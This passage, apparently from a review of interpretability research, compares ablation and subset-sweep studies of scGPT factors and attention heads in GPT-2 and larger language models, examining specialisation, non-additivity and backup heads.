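| Monocyte/macrophage AUROC | 0.951 | 0.834 | 0.5 | 74% |

The core is useful but insufficient for any threshold near the intact scores. Removing the other 60 factors together also does more damage than their single removals would suggest. The losses in this table add up to 0.756 on four scores alone, while the separate drops for those 60 factors add up to only 0.615 on all eight. This fits Kendiukhov's description of many of the later factors as broad but weak stabilisers. Under the sign rule for removals, the excess damage suggests that these factors can partly compensate for one another, although the readout could also cause it.

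Geneformer showed the opposite pattern. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) ablated internal features three at a time and found that the joint effect was 0.59 times the sum of the separate effects, compared with 0.74 times for pairs. Kendiukhov calls this redundancy, but by the same sign rule it could equally mean that the features depend on each other.

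### The 15 subsets

Kendiukhov then measured every non-empty subset of the four factors, always with the other 60 off. The best subset depends on the task:

| Score | Best subset | Share of intact score |
|---|---|---|
| Branch balanced accuracy | f00, f01, f02, f03 | 69.7% |
| Branch macro-F1 | f00, f01, f02, f03 | 71.7% |
| Stage balanced accuracy | f00, f01, f02, f03 | 44.0% |
| Stage macro-F1 | f00, f01, f02, f03 | 45.5% |
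| CD4/CD8 AUROC | f00, f02, f03 | 83.1% |
| CD4/CD8 balanced accuracy | f00, f01, f03 | 82.9% |
| Monocyte/macrophage AUROC | f01, f03 | 94.9% |
| Monocyte/macrophage balanced accuracy | f01, f03 | 92.3% |

All 15 subsets were significantly worse than the intact model on all eight scores. Kendiukhov concludes that the core consists of circuitry specialised for particular tasks, rather than factors whose effects simply add up.

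The monocyte/macrophage task provides strong evidence that the factors' contributions do not simply add up. Together, f00, f01 and f02 have an AUROC of 0.381, which is worse than guessing. Adding f03 raises it to 0.834. But f01 and f03 alone reach 0.902, so adding f00 and f02 to that pair lowers the score by 0.068, which could not happen if each factor contributed a fixed, positive amount.

f03 shows how much a factor's value can depend on what else is on. Adding it to the other three raises this one AUROC by 0.453. Removing it from the intact model lowers all eight scores by only 0.241 in total. Unless its removal improved some of the other scores considerably, f03 must matter far less to this task when the other 60 factors are present. It has the smallest drop of the four in the single removals, yet it is the only factor that appears in every best subset. The February 2026 post makes a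 related complaint about activation patching in scGPT and Geneformer, where departures from additivity were large enough to undermine the usual rankings of components.

### How far the specialisation holds up

The case for specialisation depends mostly on the monocyte/macrophage pair, and it remains fairly strong after correction for chance. The pair's AUROC of 0.902 is 94.9% of the intact score and 89% of the gain over chance. Its balanced accuracy is 0.803, a recovery of about 82%. The same pair stands out on both measures, but this is not independent confirmation because both summarise the same predictions.

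The CD4/CD8 result is much weaker. The best triple's AUROC of 0.703 is 83.1% of the intact score but only 59% of the gain over chance. It beats the full set of four by just 0.004, whereas the original adaptor's CD4/CD8 score varied with a standard deviation of 0.013 when Kendiukhov retrained it with five different random seeds. The best triple also depends on the metric. It excludes f01 when scored by AUROC and f02 when scored by balanced accuracy. Both triples contain f00 and f03, so these two probably help, but it's hard to conclude more than that.

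The whole core is the best subset for both branches and stages. This would be expected if every factor added something useful, so it isn't by itself evidence of specialisation. Removing factors one at a time gives some separate support for specialisation, since performance suffers most on branches when f01 is removed and most on stages when f00 is removed.

Kendiukhov compared each subset with the intact model but reports no tests of one subset against another, although the claim that different tasks have different best subsets is about how the subsets compare with each other. The gap of 0.068 between the pair and the full four is probably real, and a paired test over the existing 12 splits could check it without rerunning the model. Choosing the highest-scoring subset for each task also inflates its score, which matters most when the margin is small.

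The splits are not fully independent either. Kendiukhov notes that the study's main benchmark has 88 splits but only 15 different test donors. The smaller set must also reuse donors to some extent. A comparison over 12 such splits elsewhere in the study has 40 donor-level branch scores from a panel of 21 donors, and only 28 scores for the monocyte/macrophage task. Reusing donors makes small differences look more certain than they are, though it could hardly explain a drop in branch accuracy from 0.820 to 0.572.

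The sweep was exhaustive only over combinations of the four core factors. The full set of 64 factors has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ subsets, including 635,376 sets of exactly four. Kendiukhov chose the four by their single effects in the intact model, so a different four might do better alone. The study gives no scores for random sets of four, so we can't tell how unusual the core's performance is. We also can't tell from the sweep how the four interact in the intact algorithm, because the other 60 factors were off in every run.

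### What a fixed readout does to the scores

Kendiukhov trained the readouts with all 64 factors on and kept them fixed during the ablations. Kendiukhov states that the tests therefore measure what the existing algorithm uses, not whether it could recover after retraining.

The consequence for the subset scores is larger than that caveat may suggest. The matrix's output is a sum of terms (x · rᵢ) wᵢ, one for each factor. The adaptor is linear too. It subtracts a constant b and multiplies by a matrix W, so with only the factors in S on:

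z(S) = sum over i in S of (x · rᵢ) W wᵢ − W b

Each factor adds the same term to z regardless of which other factors are on. Any interaction between factors in the scores must therefore come from the readout or from the scoring, which counts correct labels or compares ranks. In a transformer with many layers, later components could also produce interactions.

A small invented example shows how this could produce a score below chance. Suppose the readout adds up evidence that a cell is a macrophage, monocytes always get zero, and two factors contribute as follows:

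| Factors on | Macrophage's score | Monocyte's score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| f03 | +5 | 0 | 1 |
| f00 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| f00 and f03 | +3 | 0 | 1 |

During training, f03 outweighed the negative term that f00 adds to the readout. With f03 off, the negative term remains and every macrophage ranks below every monocyte. Yet f00 alone still separates the two types perfectly, so a new readout could rank them correctly just by flipping the sign. With both factors on, the ranking is right, but the gap between the types is narrower than with f03 alone. Scores vary in real cells, so a narrower gap means more errors and a lower AUROC.

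If the scGPT factors f01, f02 and f00 held no information about monocytes and macrophages, their AUROC would be about 0.5. Their AUROC of 0.381 means the readout tends to rank the cells backwards, and reversing the ranking would give 0.619. A readout retrained on those three factors would be fitted to the direction that worked on its training donors, so it would fall well below 0.5 only if the relationship reversed in the test donors. The damage from f00 is therefore more likely due to a mismatch with the readout than to a lack of useful information in f00. The same mismatch could explain why the pair of f01 and f03 beats the full core. In the intact model, 60 other factors may offset f00, but the core lacks them.

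The finding that the monocyte/macrophage task uses f01 and f03 means only that the existing readout does best with those two when 60 others are missing. A new readout might do better with f00 and f02 included, or at least no worse, since it could learn to ignore most of what they add.

Two results in the study partly indicate how much of the core's shortfall retraining would remove. In one experiment, Kendiukhov trained an adaptor that takes the full pooled matrices and outputs four numbers per cell instead of ten, and fitted new readouts to its output. The four-factor core also provides only four independent numbers per cell, one from each factor.

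| Score | Four factors, fixed readout | Four trained numbers, new readout |
|---|---|---|
| Branch balanced accuracy | 0.572 | 0.801 |
| Stage balanced accuracy | 0.191 | 0.540 |
| CD4/CD8 AUROC | 0.699 | 0.845 |
| Monocyte/macrophage AUROC | 0.834 | 0.953 |

Four numbers can therefore be enough if they are learned in training. Either the core has the wrong four numbers or the readout doesn't suit them. This comparison changes both the numbers and the readout, so it can't separate the two explanations.

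In the compression experiments, Kendiukhov also cut the L2H5 matrix to its 32, 16 and 8 largest factors, retraining the adaptor and readouts each time. With 32 factors, six of the eight scores were significantly worse, and the smaller versions degraded substantially. If the factors are numbered by size, the eight-factor version contains the whole core (f00 to f03) plus four more factors. It still did poorly with a readout trained for it, so the fixed readout is unlikely to be the only reason the core falls short. Retraining the adaptor and readout on the core alone would measure how much of the shortfall the fixed readout causes.

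### The same four in a sparser version

Kendiukhov also pruned the 64-factor matrix to 16 factors and kept only the 60 most heavily weighted input genes and 60 output genes in each factor. This left 1,920 active weights in a file of about 125 kilobytes. After Kendiukhov retrained the adaptor and readouts, the sparse version was significantly worse than the 64-factor version on at least six of the eight scores and performed about as well as the simpler methods in the study's benchmark.

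In the sparse version, f00, f01, f02 and f03 again had the largest impact when removed individually. They accounted for 68.9% of the total impact, and the top eight factors for 87.2%. Since this version had newly trained readouts, the ranking doesn't seem to depend on one particular fit. But this isn't an independent replication, because the sparse factors are trimmed copies of the originals. The somewhat higher share for the top four is also unsurprising, since the total includes only 16 factors instead of 64.

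The summed drops that Kendiukhov lists for the four sparse factors are identical, to the third decimal, to those for the 64-factor version. Two models with different weights, readouts and accuracy are unlikely to agree so closely, so one list is probably a copy of the other and needs correcting. The text also orders the factors f01, f02, f00, f03, but f00 ranks above f02 in the listed drops. If the drops belong to the sparse version, the figure of 0.615 for the other 60 factors is wrong, and so is the estimate of how far the core's shortfall exceeds those factors' separate effects. The keep-only scores and the subset sweep don't depend on these numbers.

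## Subset sweeps over attention heads in language models

Attention heads can interact more directly than the scGPT factors, because the outputs of earlier heads feed into heads in later layers. Aghilar and colleagues measured these interactions in GPT-2 small by scoring all 1,024 subsets of ten heads on the indirect-object task.

### Ten heads from the indirect-object circuit

Aghilar and colleagues chose the ten heads in advance to cover five roles in Wang and colleagues' circuit: three name-movers, all four S-inhibition heads, and one head each for induction, duplicate tokens and previous tokens. These may therefore not be the ten heads with the largest effects. The other 134 heads and all the MLP layers stayed on in every run.

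In the baseline model, all ten heads give their average output. A head's gain "alone" is the rise in the logit difference when only that head is restored. Most rankings of heads instead measure the fall when one head is removed from the intact model. The table also gives each head's smallest and largest gain over the 512 possible settings of the other nine heads.

| Head | Role | Gain alone | Smallest gain | Largest gain |
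|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | name-mover | −0.052 | −0.271 | 0.534 |
| 9.6 | name-mover | 0.153 | −1.214 | 0.191 |
| 10.0 | name-mover | −0.235 | −0.245 | 0.783 |
| 7.3 | S-inhibition | 0.222 | 0.135 | 0.652 |
| 7.9 | S-inhibition | 0.457 | 0.366 | 1.130 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | 0.467 | 0.320 | 1.815 |
| 8.10 | S-inhibition | 0.422 | 0.274 | 1.270 |
| 5.5 | induction | 0.369 | 0.222 | 1.508 |
| 3.0 | duplicate-token | 0.320 | 0.156 | 1.116 |
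| 4.11 | previous-token | −0.020 | −0.041 | 0.441 |

These averages barely changed across the five prompt samples, with a standard deviation of at most 0.03 for nearly every head. The rankings of the roles also stayed similar when Aghilar and colleagues left out a head or replaced it with another that had the same role.

Heads 10.0, 9.9 and 4.11 don't help when restored alone, but each adds between 0.44 and 0.78 in its best setting. Their known roles suggest that they depend on other heads. Without the S-inhibition heads to direct its attention, a restored name-mover (10.0 or 9.9) probably copies the wrong name about as readily as the right one. Head 4.11 writes information that induction heads such as 5.5 read, so it contributes less when 5.5 is off.

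Aghilar and colleagues describe these three heads as nearly invisible to activation patching. This is true when one head is patched into a model with the other nine ablated, but ordinary ablation might still detect them. The heads seem to be inputs of AND connections, which can be detected by removing a single head but not by restoring one. Removing a head from the intact model is one of the 512 settings, and for a name-mover it could be close to the best one.

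Head 9.6 is harder to explain. Turning it on lowers the logit difference by 1.214 in its worst setting. Aghilar and colleagues attribute this to the head, which they say is known to be a backup or negative name-mover, but Wang and colleagues list it as one of the three regular name-movers.

### Which roles need each other

A pair's synergy and redundancy scores are its most extreme interactions over the 256 settings of the other eight heads. The table averages these scores over all pairs with the same two roles.

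| Roles | Pairs of heads | Synergy | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction and S-inhibition | 4 | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Induction and previous-token | 1 | 0.282 | 0.000 |
| Two name-movers | 3 | 0.272 | 0.165 |
| Duplicate-token and S-inhibition | 4 | 0.266 | 0.000 |
| Name-mover and S-inhibition | 12 | 0.203 | 0.166 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 6 | 0.200 | 0.039 |
| Duplicate-token and previous-token | 1 | 0.024 | 0.067 |
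| Duplicate-token and induction | 1 | 0.000 | 0.226 |

Most of this fits the circuit Wang and colleagues described. The induction head and the duplicate-token head both send the S-inhibition heads information about which name was repeated. Each can partly replace the other, so the two are redundant but not synergistic. Both depend on the S-inhibition heads to pass that information on, so each has synergy with those heads and almost no redundancy.

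The near-zero scores for the duplicate-token and previous-token heads are less expected, since Chen and colleagues found that induction heads need input from both kinds. The circuit's two other duplicate-token heads stayed on throughout the sweep and may have supplied the missing input.

Aghilar and colleagues' averages show more synergy than redundancy among both the name-movers and the S-inhibition heads, although they say in places that heads with the same role are mainly redundant. Another figure in their text must be wrong. They put the net score (synergy minus redundancy) of the strongest induction and S-inhibition pair at 0.193, but the average over all four such pairs is 0.380, and the strongest pair can't be below the average.

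Because every score is an extreme value, the effects of a pair with a synergy of 0.383 might just add up in most of the other 255 settings. The scores also don't show which subsets would pass a keep-only test.

### The same scores with 26 heads

Aghilar and colleagues repeated the analysis with 26 heads, so the baseline had 16 more heads ablated than before. Testing every subset of 26 heads is impractical, so the new extremes presumably come from a sample of subsets and may understate the true ones.

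Some individual scores changed greatly. The gain from head 8.6 on its own fell from 0.467 to 0.017, which would move the head from the top of the ranking to near the middle. Head 5.5's largest gain rose from 1.508 to 3.373. Synergy between induction and S-inhibition heads stayed high, at 0.475 compared with a redundancy of 0.045. But the S-inhibition heads now showed slightly more redundancy than synergy among themselves (0.158 and 0.148), and duplicate-token and induction heads showed some redundancy and some synergy. Whether two roles appear redundant therefore depends on which other heads the researcher switches off.

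The larger group includes the two negative name-movers. Restoring one of them, head 10.7, raises the logit difference by 1.052 when the other 25 heads are off but lowers it by 2.016 in its worst setting. A negative name-mover reduces the score of whichever name it attends to. It probably suppresses "John" when the circuit is off and "Mary" when the S-inhibition heads direct it there. The interaction between negative name-movers and S-inhibition heads is strongly negative (−0.877 on average). Aghilar and colleagues count this as redundancy, but it looks more like interference, since neither type of head can do the other's job.

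### Sets of five heads in larger models

Philip Quirke's *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* starts from the opposite baseline, the intact model, and removes heads from it. The study covers three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The prompts cover arithmetic, number comparisons, number properties such as being odd or even, dates, and clock times, with factual questions as a control.

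Quirke zeroed each head in turn and measured the damage, defined as the fall in the log-probability of the correct answer. A head's selectivity is its damage to one task minus its largest damage to any other task. For each of the 18 combinations of model and task, Quirke took the five most selective heads and removed each of their 31 non-empty subsets. Of the 18 five-head sets, 13 were cleanly selective, two damaged their own task but also others, and three weren't selective at all.

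Some tasks depend mostly on one head and others on several. The table compares single removals with the removal of all five heads.

| Model and task | Largest single damage | Sum of the five single damages | Damage from removing all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, arithmetic | 0.258 | 0.385 | 0.364 |
| Qwen, number properties | 0.154 | 0.286 | 0.242 |
| Llama, arithmetic | 0.042 | 0.184 | 0.166 |
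| Llama, number properties | 0.177 | 0.631 | 0.545 |
| Mistral, number properties | 0.175 | 0.718 | 0.543 |

In Qwen, head 12 of layer 23 alone causes 71% of the joint damage to arithmetic. In Llama, the largest damage to number properties from any single head is only a third of the joint damage. In all five rows, the joint damage is somewhat smaller than the sum of the individual damages, so there is no sign that these heads compensate for one another.

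The damage is modest in absolute terms, since a fall of 0.364 makes the correct answer about 30% less probable and often leaves it the top choice. The rest of the model was on in every run, so the 31 subsets don't show what the five heads could do alone.

### Needed heads that don't carry the computation

Quirke then asked what these necessary heads contribute, using three further tests:

- Can a simple classifier read the requested task from the head's output?
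- After the head is ablated, does restoring its own output in the same prompt repair the damage?
- Does moving its output into a different prompt make the model perform the first prompt's computation there?

Qwen's five heads for clock times are the clearest example. Removing all five lowers the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875. Restoring the leading head's output over the prompt repairs 82% of the damage caused by removing that head, compared with only 6% when its output is restored over the answer. The head therefore affects the answer mainly while the model processes the prompt. If the head's output carried an instruction to add, moving it from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt should make the model add.

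The move raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.209, but a control that moved the head's output between prompts requesting the same operation produced a larger increase, 1.338. The head seems to carry general information about the source prompt rather than anything specific to addition.

No head or set of heads passed the transfer test. One Llama head for number properties had an almost perfect repair score of 1.00, but moving its output changed the relevant log-probability by 0.001. The full test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computational task.

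Quirke also checked whether the method could detect a transferable state when one existed. Adding a known task vector to a Qwen prompt that left the task open raised the success rate from 27% to 80%. When the prompt explicitly requested a different task, the same vector never worked. In a tiny transformer trained on addition and subtraction, the method overrode the requested operation in only one of three training runs, because the other two never formed a compact state to transfer. A failed transfer in the large models is therefore weak evidence that no such state exists.

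The results limit what we can conclude from a removal test. A head may be necessary only because it keeps the prompt's context intact for later layers. Such a head would be unlikely to do the task alone.

### What a claim of specialisation requires

Suppose that removing some heads lowers a model's arithmetic score by 40 points and its reading score by 2. This is a single dissociation. The heads may be specialised for arithmetic, or almost any damage might lower arithmetic scores more than reading scores.

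A double dissociation rules out that explanation. It requires a second set of heads whose removal damages reading much more than arithmetic. If arithmetic were simply more fragile, removing either set would damage arithmetic more than reading. The sets should be about the same size, both tests should use the same replacement values, and neither score should be near its floor before removal.

Backup components can also produce a misleading single dissociation. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) found that removing head 0.1 from GPT-2 small lowered performance by 4.6% on sequences of numerals and by 91.9% on sequences of number words, though the circuits for the two tasks share many parts. The suggested explanation is that the model has backup paths for numerals, in which case it might normally use head 0.1 for numerals too but still perform well without it.

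Quirke's data contain a double dissociation, although the study doesn't present it as one. Each set's largest damage to any other task gives an upper limit for the missing entries:

| Heads removed from Llama | Damage to arithmetic | Damage to number properties |
|---|---|---|
| Five arithmetic heads | 0.166 | at most 0.005 |
| Five number-property heads | at most 0.014 | 0.545 |

This is fairly good evidence that the two tasks rely on different heads. But Quirke selected the heads for this contrast, using only 25 prompts per task, so the figures probably overstate the contrast. It can also disappear in the answers a model writes. Removing Qwen's five arithmetic heads lowered correct answers by 10 percentage points on arithmetic and by as much as 17.5 on another task. The effect of removing Llama's number-property heads was more specific to their task, with a loss of 7.5 points on that task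 and at most 2.5 on any other.

### The case for specialised heads

Bair and colleagues found much larger effects. They used sparse recovery to choose five heads for each of four abilities in six Llama and Qwen models. The table gives the average losses in two of those models. "General" is the average of four multiple-choice benchmarks, and the loss for swearing is the reduction in the number of swear words the model writes.

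| Ability | Llama-3.1-8B: ability | Llama-3.1-8B: general | Qwen-2.5-7B: ability | Qwen-2.5-7B: general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths | 40.6 | 1.0 | 60.5 | 1.0 |
| Writing code | 11.7 | 0.7 | 34.9 | 3.7 |
| Swearing | 80.0 | 0.5 | 61.2 | 0.3 |
| Rhyming | 18.3 | 2.7 | 27.7 | 3.6 |

The Llama model's general fragility to losing heads explains little of the drop in its maths scores. Removing five random heads lowered its scores on the general benchmarks about as much as removing the selected heads did, but lowered its maths scores far less. Heads selected on one maths test also mattered for another. Removing those selected on word problems lowered the plain arithmetic score by 60.2 points, and removing those selected on plain arithmetic lowered the word problem score by 37.2 points.

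Two heads accounted for most of the effect on maths, together lowering accuracy by 35 points when ablated. Earlier work on arithmetic had found that one of them attends to the first number in a sum and the other to the second, which plausibly explains their specialisation.

The comparison still does not establish a double dissociation. Bair and colleagues' main results compare each ability with the general benchmarks, but do not show how much removing the code heads harms maths or removing the rhyming heads harms code. The model chooses among fixed answers on the general benchmarks, but has to write text for code, swearing and rhyming. Heads that support writing in general could therefore look specific to any of those three. This is less of a concern for maths, because the arithmetic test also uses fixed answers.

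The remaining heads are specific partly because Bair and colleagues filtered the lists. The search sometimes returned what they call universal heads, whose ablation damages performance on nearly everything, and they removed these. In Llama-3.1-8B, ablating one such head in the second layer lowered scores by 81.3 points on maths, 63.4 on code and 37.9 on the general benchmarks. The results show that some heads matter mainly for one ability, but not that an ability depends only on such heads.

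Some heads specialise in the format of a question. In the two smaller Llama models, ablating a single head reduced accuracy to about chance on two four-option tests, one of broad knowledge and one of hazardous knowledge, but left three other benchmarks largely unaffected. A researcher who tested only hazardous knowledge might have concluded that the head stored that knowledge.

Bair and colleagues suggest that abilities are more localised in larger models, but their maths results support this only weakly. The Llama models lost 22.8, 40.8 and 40.6 points in order of size, and of the three Qwen models, the largest lost the least.

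### The case against task-specific circuits

Li and Subramani studied five models on six tasks: addition, true-or-false logic, indirect objects, a question about the colours of objects, and two sets of science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they estimated which 10% of components mattered most. A task's circuit contains the components that were in this top 10% for at least half of the prompts. They then zeroed each circuit and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts from each of the six tasks.

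Their specificity gap is the accuracy lost when a task's own circuit is removed, minus the average loss when another task's circuit is removed:

| Parts and method of choosing them | Gap with zeros (points) | Gap with averages (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers, EAP-IG | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP layers, RelP | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Single MLP neurons, EAP-IG | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Single MLP neurons, RelP | 26.8 | 30.7 |

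Both methods use gradients to estimate the effect of patching each component, but they calculate the gradients differently. With heads and MLP layers, removing another task's circuit did almost as much harm as removing the task's own. The average gap of 5.4 points for RelP comes almost entirely from two Gemma models with gaps above 13 points. In the other three models, the gaps were between −1.0 and 1.1 points.

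This result may not contradict Bair and colleagues, because the two studies removed very different components. Bair and colleagues removed five heads out of as many as 1,920. Li and Subramani's circuits include whole MLP layers, and the circuits found with EAP-IG include most of the model's MLP layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, the top 10% of components for an addition prompt contained all 28 MLP layers. In Gemma 2 2B, it contained about 24 of 26 and hardly any heads. A model without its MLP layers would fail at almost anything, so a small gap is weak evidence about whether particular heads are specialised.

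A further test partly addresses this. Li and Subramani took only the components that appeared in every prompt's circuit for a task. For each pair of tasks, they then separated the components that both tasks shared from those exclusive to one, and removed each group on its own. For most tasks, removing the exclusive components damaged the other tasks at least as much as the task they came from. Addition was the exception. When its exclusive components were removed, addition lost 95% of its accuracy and the other tasks lost 25%. Bair and colleagues, and Quirke, also found some of their clearest evidence in arithmetic, so it may be unusually well localised.

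The results for neurons show that specialisation depends on the size of the unit. Two tasks can use different neurons within the same MLP layer, so removing the whole layer would hide the difference. But the neuron circuits were much less consistent across prompts. Only about 4% of the neurons in a typical prompt's circuit belonged to the task's circuit, compared with 78% to 89% for heads and MLP layers. Removing the neuron circuit for the indirect-object task left accuracy on that task unchanged, probably because the neurons that recur across prompts respond to the sentence pattern, while those that select the name vary.

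The components chosen depend on the method as much as on the task. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task shared only 23% of their combined components, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. Estimates from single prompts are also noisy. Quirke cites a 2025 finding by Méloux, Portet and Peyrard that circuits from common methods change when the inputs or settings change slightly.

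### Heads whose removal improves a task

Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, used a small subset sweep to look for heads that models do better without. They removed each head in turn, selected the ten whose removal helped most, and scored all 175 combinations of one, two or three of those heads. They chose the best combination on one group of examples and tested it on another.

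The chosen removal raised accuracy in all 12 combinations of three models with about 3 billion parameters and four tasks:

| Task | SmolLM3: intact → ablated | Qwen2.5-3B: intact → ablated | Llama-3.2-3B: intact → ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 70.4% → 83.5% | 89.5% → 90.9% | 68.0% → 74.3% |
| Yes-or-no reading questions | 82.6% → 84.9% | 80.2% → 82.4% | 78.7% → 81.3% |
| Choosing a sentence ending | 75.8% → 77.1% | 75.0% → 76.7% | 71.6% → 73.8% |
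| Writing code | 50.4% → 52.0% | 60.4% → 62.2% | 47.8% → 53.0% |

Selection does not inflate these gains because they are measured on separate test examples. Some are still small, such as Qwen's gain in arithmetic of 14 extra correct answers out of 1,000, which could be chance. SmolLM3 gets 131 extra correct answers in arithmetic.

These gains mean that trained language models violate monotonicity on ordinary benchmarks, and that the intact model's score is not an upper limit on v(S). A core could also match the intact model's score partly because turning off harmful heads makes up for the loss of useful ones.

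Nguyen and colleagues also show how successful training could produce such a head. In their toy problem, a small attention model learns two tasks equally often. Both inputs contain a random value U, which is 1 or −1:

Task A: output = bV

Task B: output = aU + cW

V and W are independent random values of the same kind, and *a*, *b* and *c* are positive constants. Task A needs a weight of 0 on U, and task B needs a weight of *a*. The model must use one weight for both, so the best compromise is *a*/2. Nguyen and colleagues prove that training from small random starting values concentrates this conflicting weight in a particular head.

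If that head carries nothing else, removing it changes the weight on U from a/2 to 0. Since U² is always 1, the squared errors are:

| | Task A | Task B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head on | a²/4 | a²/4 | a²/4 |
| Head off | 0 | a² | a²/2 |

Removing the head makes performance on task A perfect but doubles the average error, so the head is worth keeping overall even though it harms task A. It is still unclear whether such conflicts caused the gains in the three language models.

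## Whether the effects of components add up

Single ablations predict the damage from removing several components only if the separate effects add up. To check, a researcher removes a set M all at once and subtracts the damage that each member does alone:

excess(M) = d(M) − sum of d(i) for every component i in M

Here d is the drop in score. When components are removed, a positive excess suggests redundancy and a negative one suggests dependence, for example between successive steps on one path. Many papers instead report the ratio of the joint drop to the sum of the individual drops, which is above 1 when the excess is positive.

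The same calculation on random sets of equal size provides a baseline, which is needed because removing any eleven heads disturbs the layers after them. If that disturbance grows faster than the number of heads removed, every large set will have a positive excess, whether or not its members perform the same function.

Some definitions of a good explanation assume that effects add up. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) cite criteria that Jacovi and Goldberg proposed in 2020, under which removing component A has the same effect whether or not component B is present. They say this assumption often fails in neural networks because heads interact through the residual stream and later components compensate for missing ones.

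### The name-movers and their backups

The clearest failure of additivity is in the indirect-object circuit. Gong and colleagues removed the three regular name-mover heads and the eight backup name-movers from GPT-2 small, separately and together. The intact model's logit difference was 2.57.

| Heads removed | Sum of single damages | Joint damage | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 regular name-movers | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.9 |
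| 8 backup name-movers | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.8 |
| all 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 | 1.9 |
| random heads, same number | – | – | about 1 |

Neither group has a positive excess by itself, so a researcher who tested only the three name-movers would conclude that their effects add up. The redundancy is between the two groups. Removing the backups causes damage of 0.30 when the regular name-movers are on and 1.02 when they are off. The difference, 0.72, is more than half of the damage from removing both groups.

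With a threshold of 2, neither group is necessary, because the model still scores about 2.3 when either one is removed alone. The eleven heads together are necessary, because the score falls to 1.27 without them. That is still about half the intact score, so other parts of the model must also favour the right name.

Gong and colleagues also measured how strongly each group's output pushes directly towards the right name and away from the wrong one:

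| Heads | Intact model | Regular name-movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 regular name-movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backup name-movers | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Logit difference of the model | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The regular name-movers contribute nearly all of the logit difference in the intact model, yet removing them lowers it by only 11%. The eight known backup heads restore 1.11 of the lost logit difference and other heads restore 1.16, so the known backups account for about half of the compensation by heads.

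Gong and colleagues tested whether the backups' response matters by removing the regular name-movers while holding the backups at their outputs from the intact model. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. The response is also gradual. Removing a single backup lowered the logit difference by an average of 0.046 with no regular name-movers removed, 0.059 with one removed, 0.083 with two and 0.102 with three, while the effect of removing a random head stayed at about 0.01.

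### Why single ablations can miss a backup

If removing one attention head barely changes a model's performance, the head may be useless, or another component may make up for its loss. Kadem and Zheng recount that in 2019 Michel and colleagues removed the 144 heads of BERT, an early language model, one at a time and found that most contributed little. That experiment could not show how many of those heads had a backup.

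Gong and colleagues prove that this ambiguity can be complete. Their example has a main path, a backup b and an irrelevant component n:

score = q + (1 − q) × b

The main path sets q to 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off. Components b and n are each 1 when on and 0 when ablated, but n does not appear in the formula. When the main path is on, the score is 1 whatever b is, so ablating b has no effect. Gradient methods also fail to detect b, because the slope of the score with respect to b is 1 − q, which is zero. So b and n have the same activation, the same slope and the same effect when ablated alone. When the main path is off, the score equals b, so ablating b lowers it from 1 to 0, while ablating n still has no effect.

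The proof covers a perfectly dormant backup. The real backups are only partly dormant, and other measurements of the intact model can find them. For example, they attend to the indirect object's name 5.8 times as strongly as other heads do, and ranking heads by that attention alone identifies them very well. But this requires knowing in advance what a name-mover attends to.

### Ranking heads by how much their effect grows

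Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation, starts with a set S that the researcher already knows to be important. It measures each remaining head's effect twice, once with S on and once with S off, and ranks the heads by the growth:

growth(u) = E(removing u when S is off) − E(removing u when S is on)

E is the size of the change in the model's output. For each possible next token k, let c(k) be the change in its logit and p(k) its probability in the intact model. Then:

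E = average over prompts of [ sum over k of p(k) × (c(k) − c̄)² ]

Here c̄ is the average change, weighted by the same probabilities. Subtracting it means that raising every logit equally counts as no change, since doing so leaves the probabilities the same. The method can be used on prompts without knowing the correct answers.

Measuring the effect of each head u twice, once with the set S intact and once with S removed, captures the total of u's interactions with S, of every order. If S consists of A and B, the change in u's effect when S is removed equals the pair terms for u with A and u with B, plus the three-way term for u, A and B. The method doesn't give the separate terms, so large terms with opposite signs could cancel unnoticed. For GPT-2 small, it takes 283 runs over the prompts in addition to the intact reference run, and about six seconds on one GPU.

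The next table shows how well four rankings separate the eight known backups from the other 133 heads. The score is an AUROC, here the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen head from the other 133.

| Ranking | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Effect of removing the head from the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based estimate in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of removing the head after the name-movers are off | 0.758 |
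| Growth between the two | 0.941 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the two states. When Gong and colleagues applied the same subtraction to the gradient-based estimate, its AUROC rose from 0.665 to 0.938. The choice of replacement value mattered little, with AUROCs between 0.941 and 0.974 for zeros, averages, resampled values and random noise.

They also checked whether any similar disturbance would expose the backups. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they chose the 16 that best matched the name-movers in damage, change to the output and depth. When they removed those sets instead of the name-movers, the average AUROC was about 0.40, which is worse than chance, so the backups respond specifically to the loss of the name-movers.

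Despite the AUROC of 0.941, only four of the eight highest-ranked heads are known backups, and the top 20 contain about six. Some of the others may be backups that the 2022 study missed. Gong and colleagues built a second list of dormant name-movers from attention patterns and direct contributions in the intact model. Two of its five heads (11.1 and 11.6) were not among the eight known backups.

The evidence from other models is weaker. Gong and colleagues took eight models with 160 million to 8 billion parameters, removed the four strongest induction heads from each, and then removed ten more heads chosen by growth. The total damage to copying was 1.9 to 22.5 times as large as when the ten were picked at random. This tests whether the ten heads matter, but heads can matter without being backups. In three of the eight models, removing heads chosen by their ordinary single effects did more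 damage than removing those chosen by growth.

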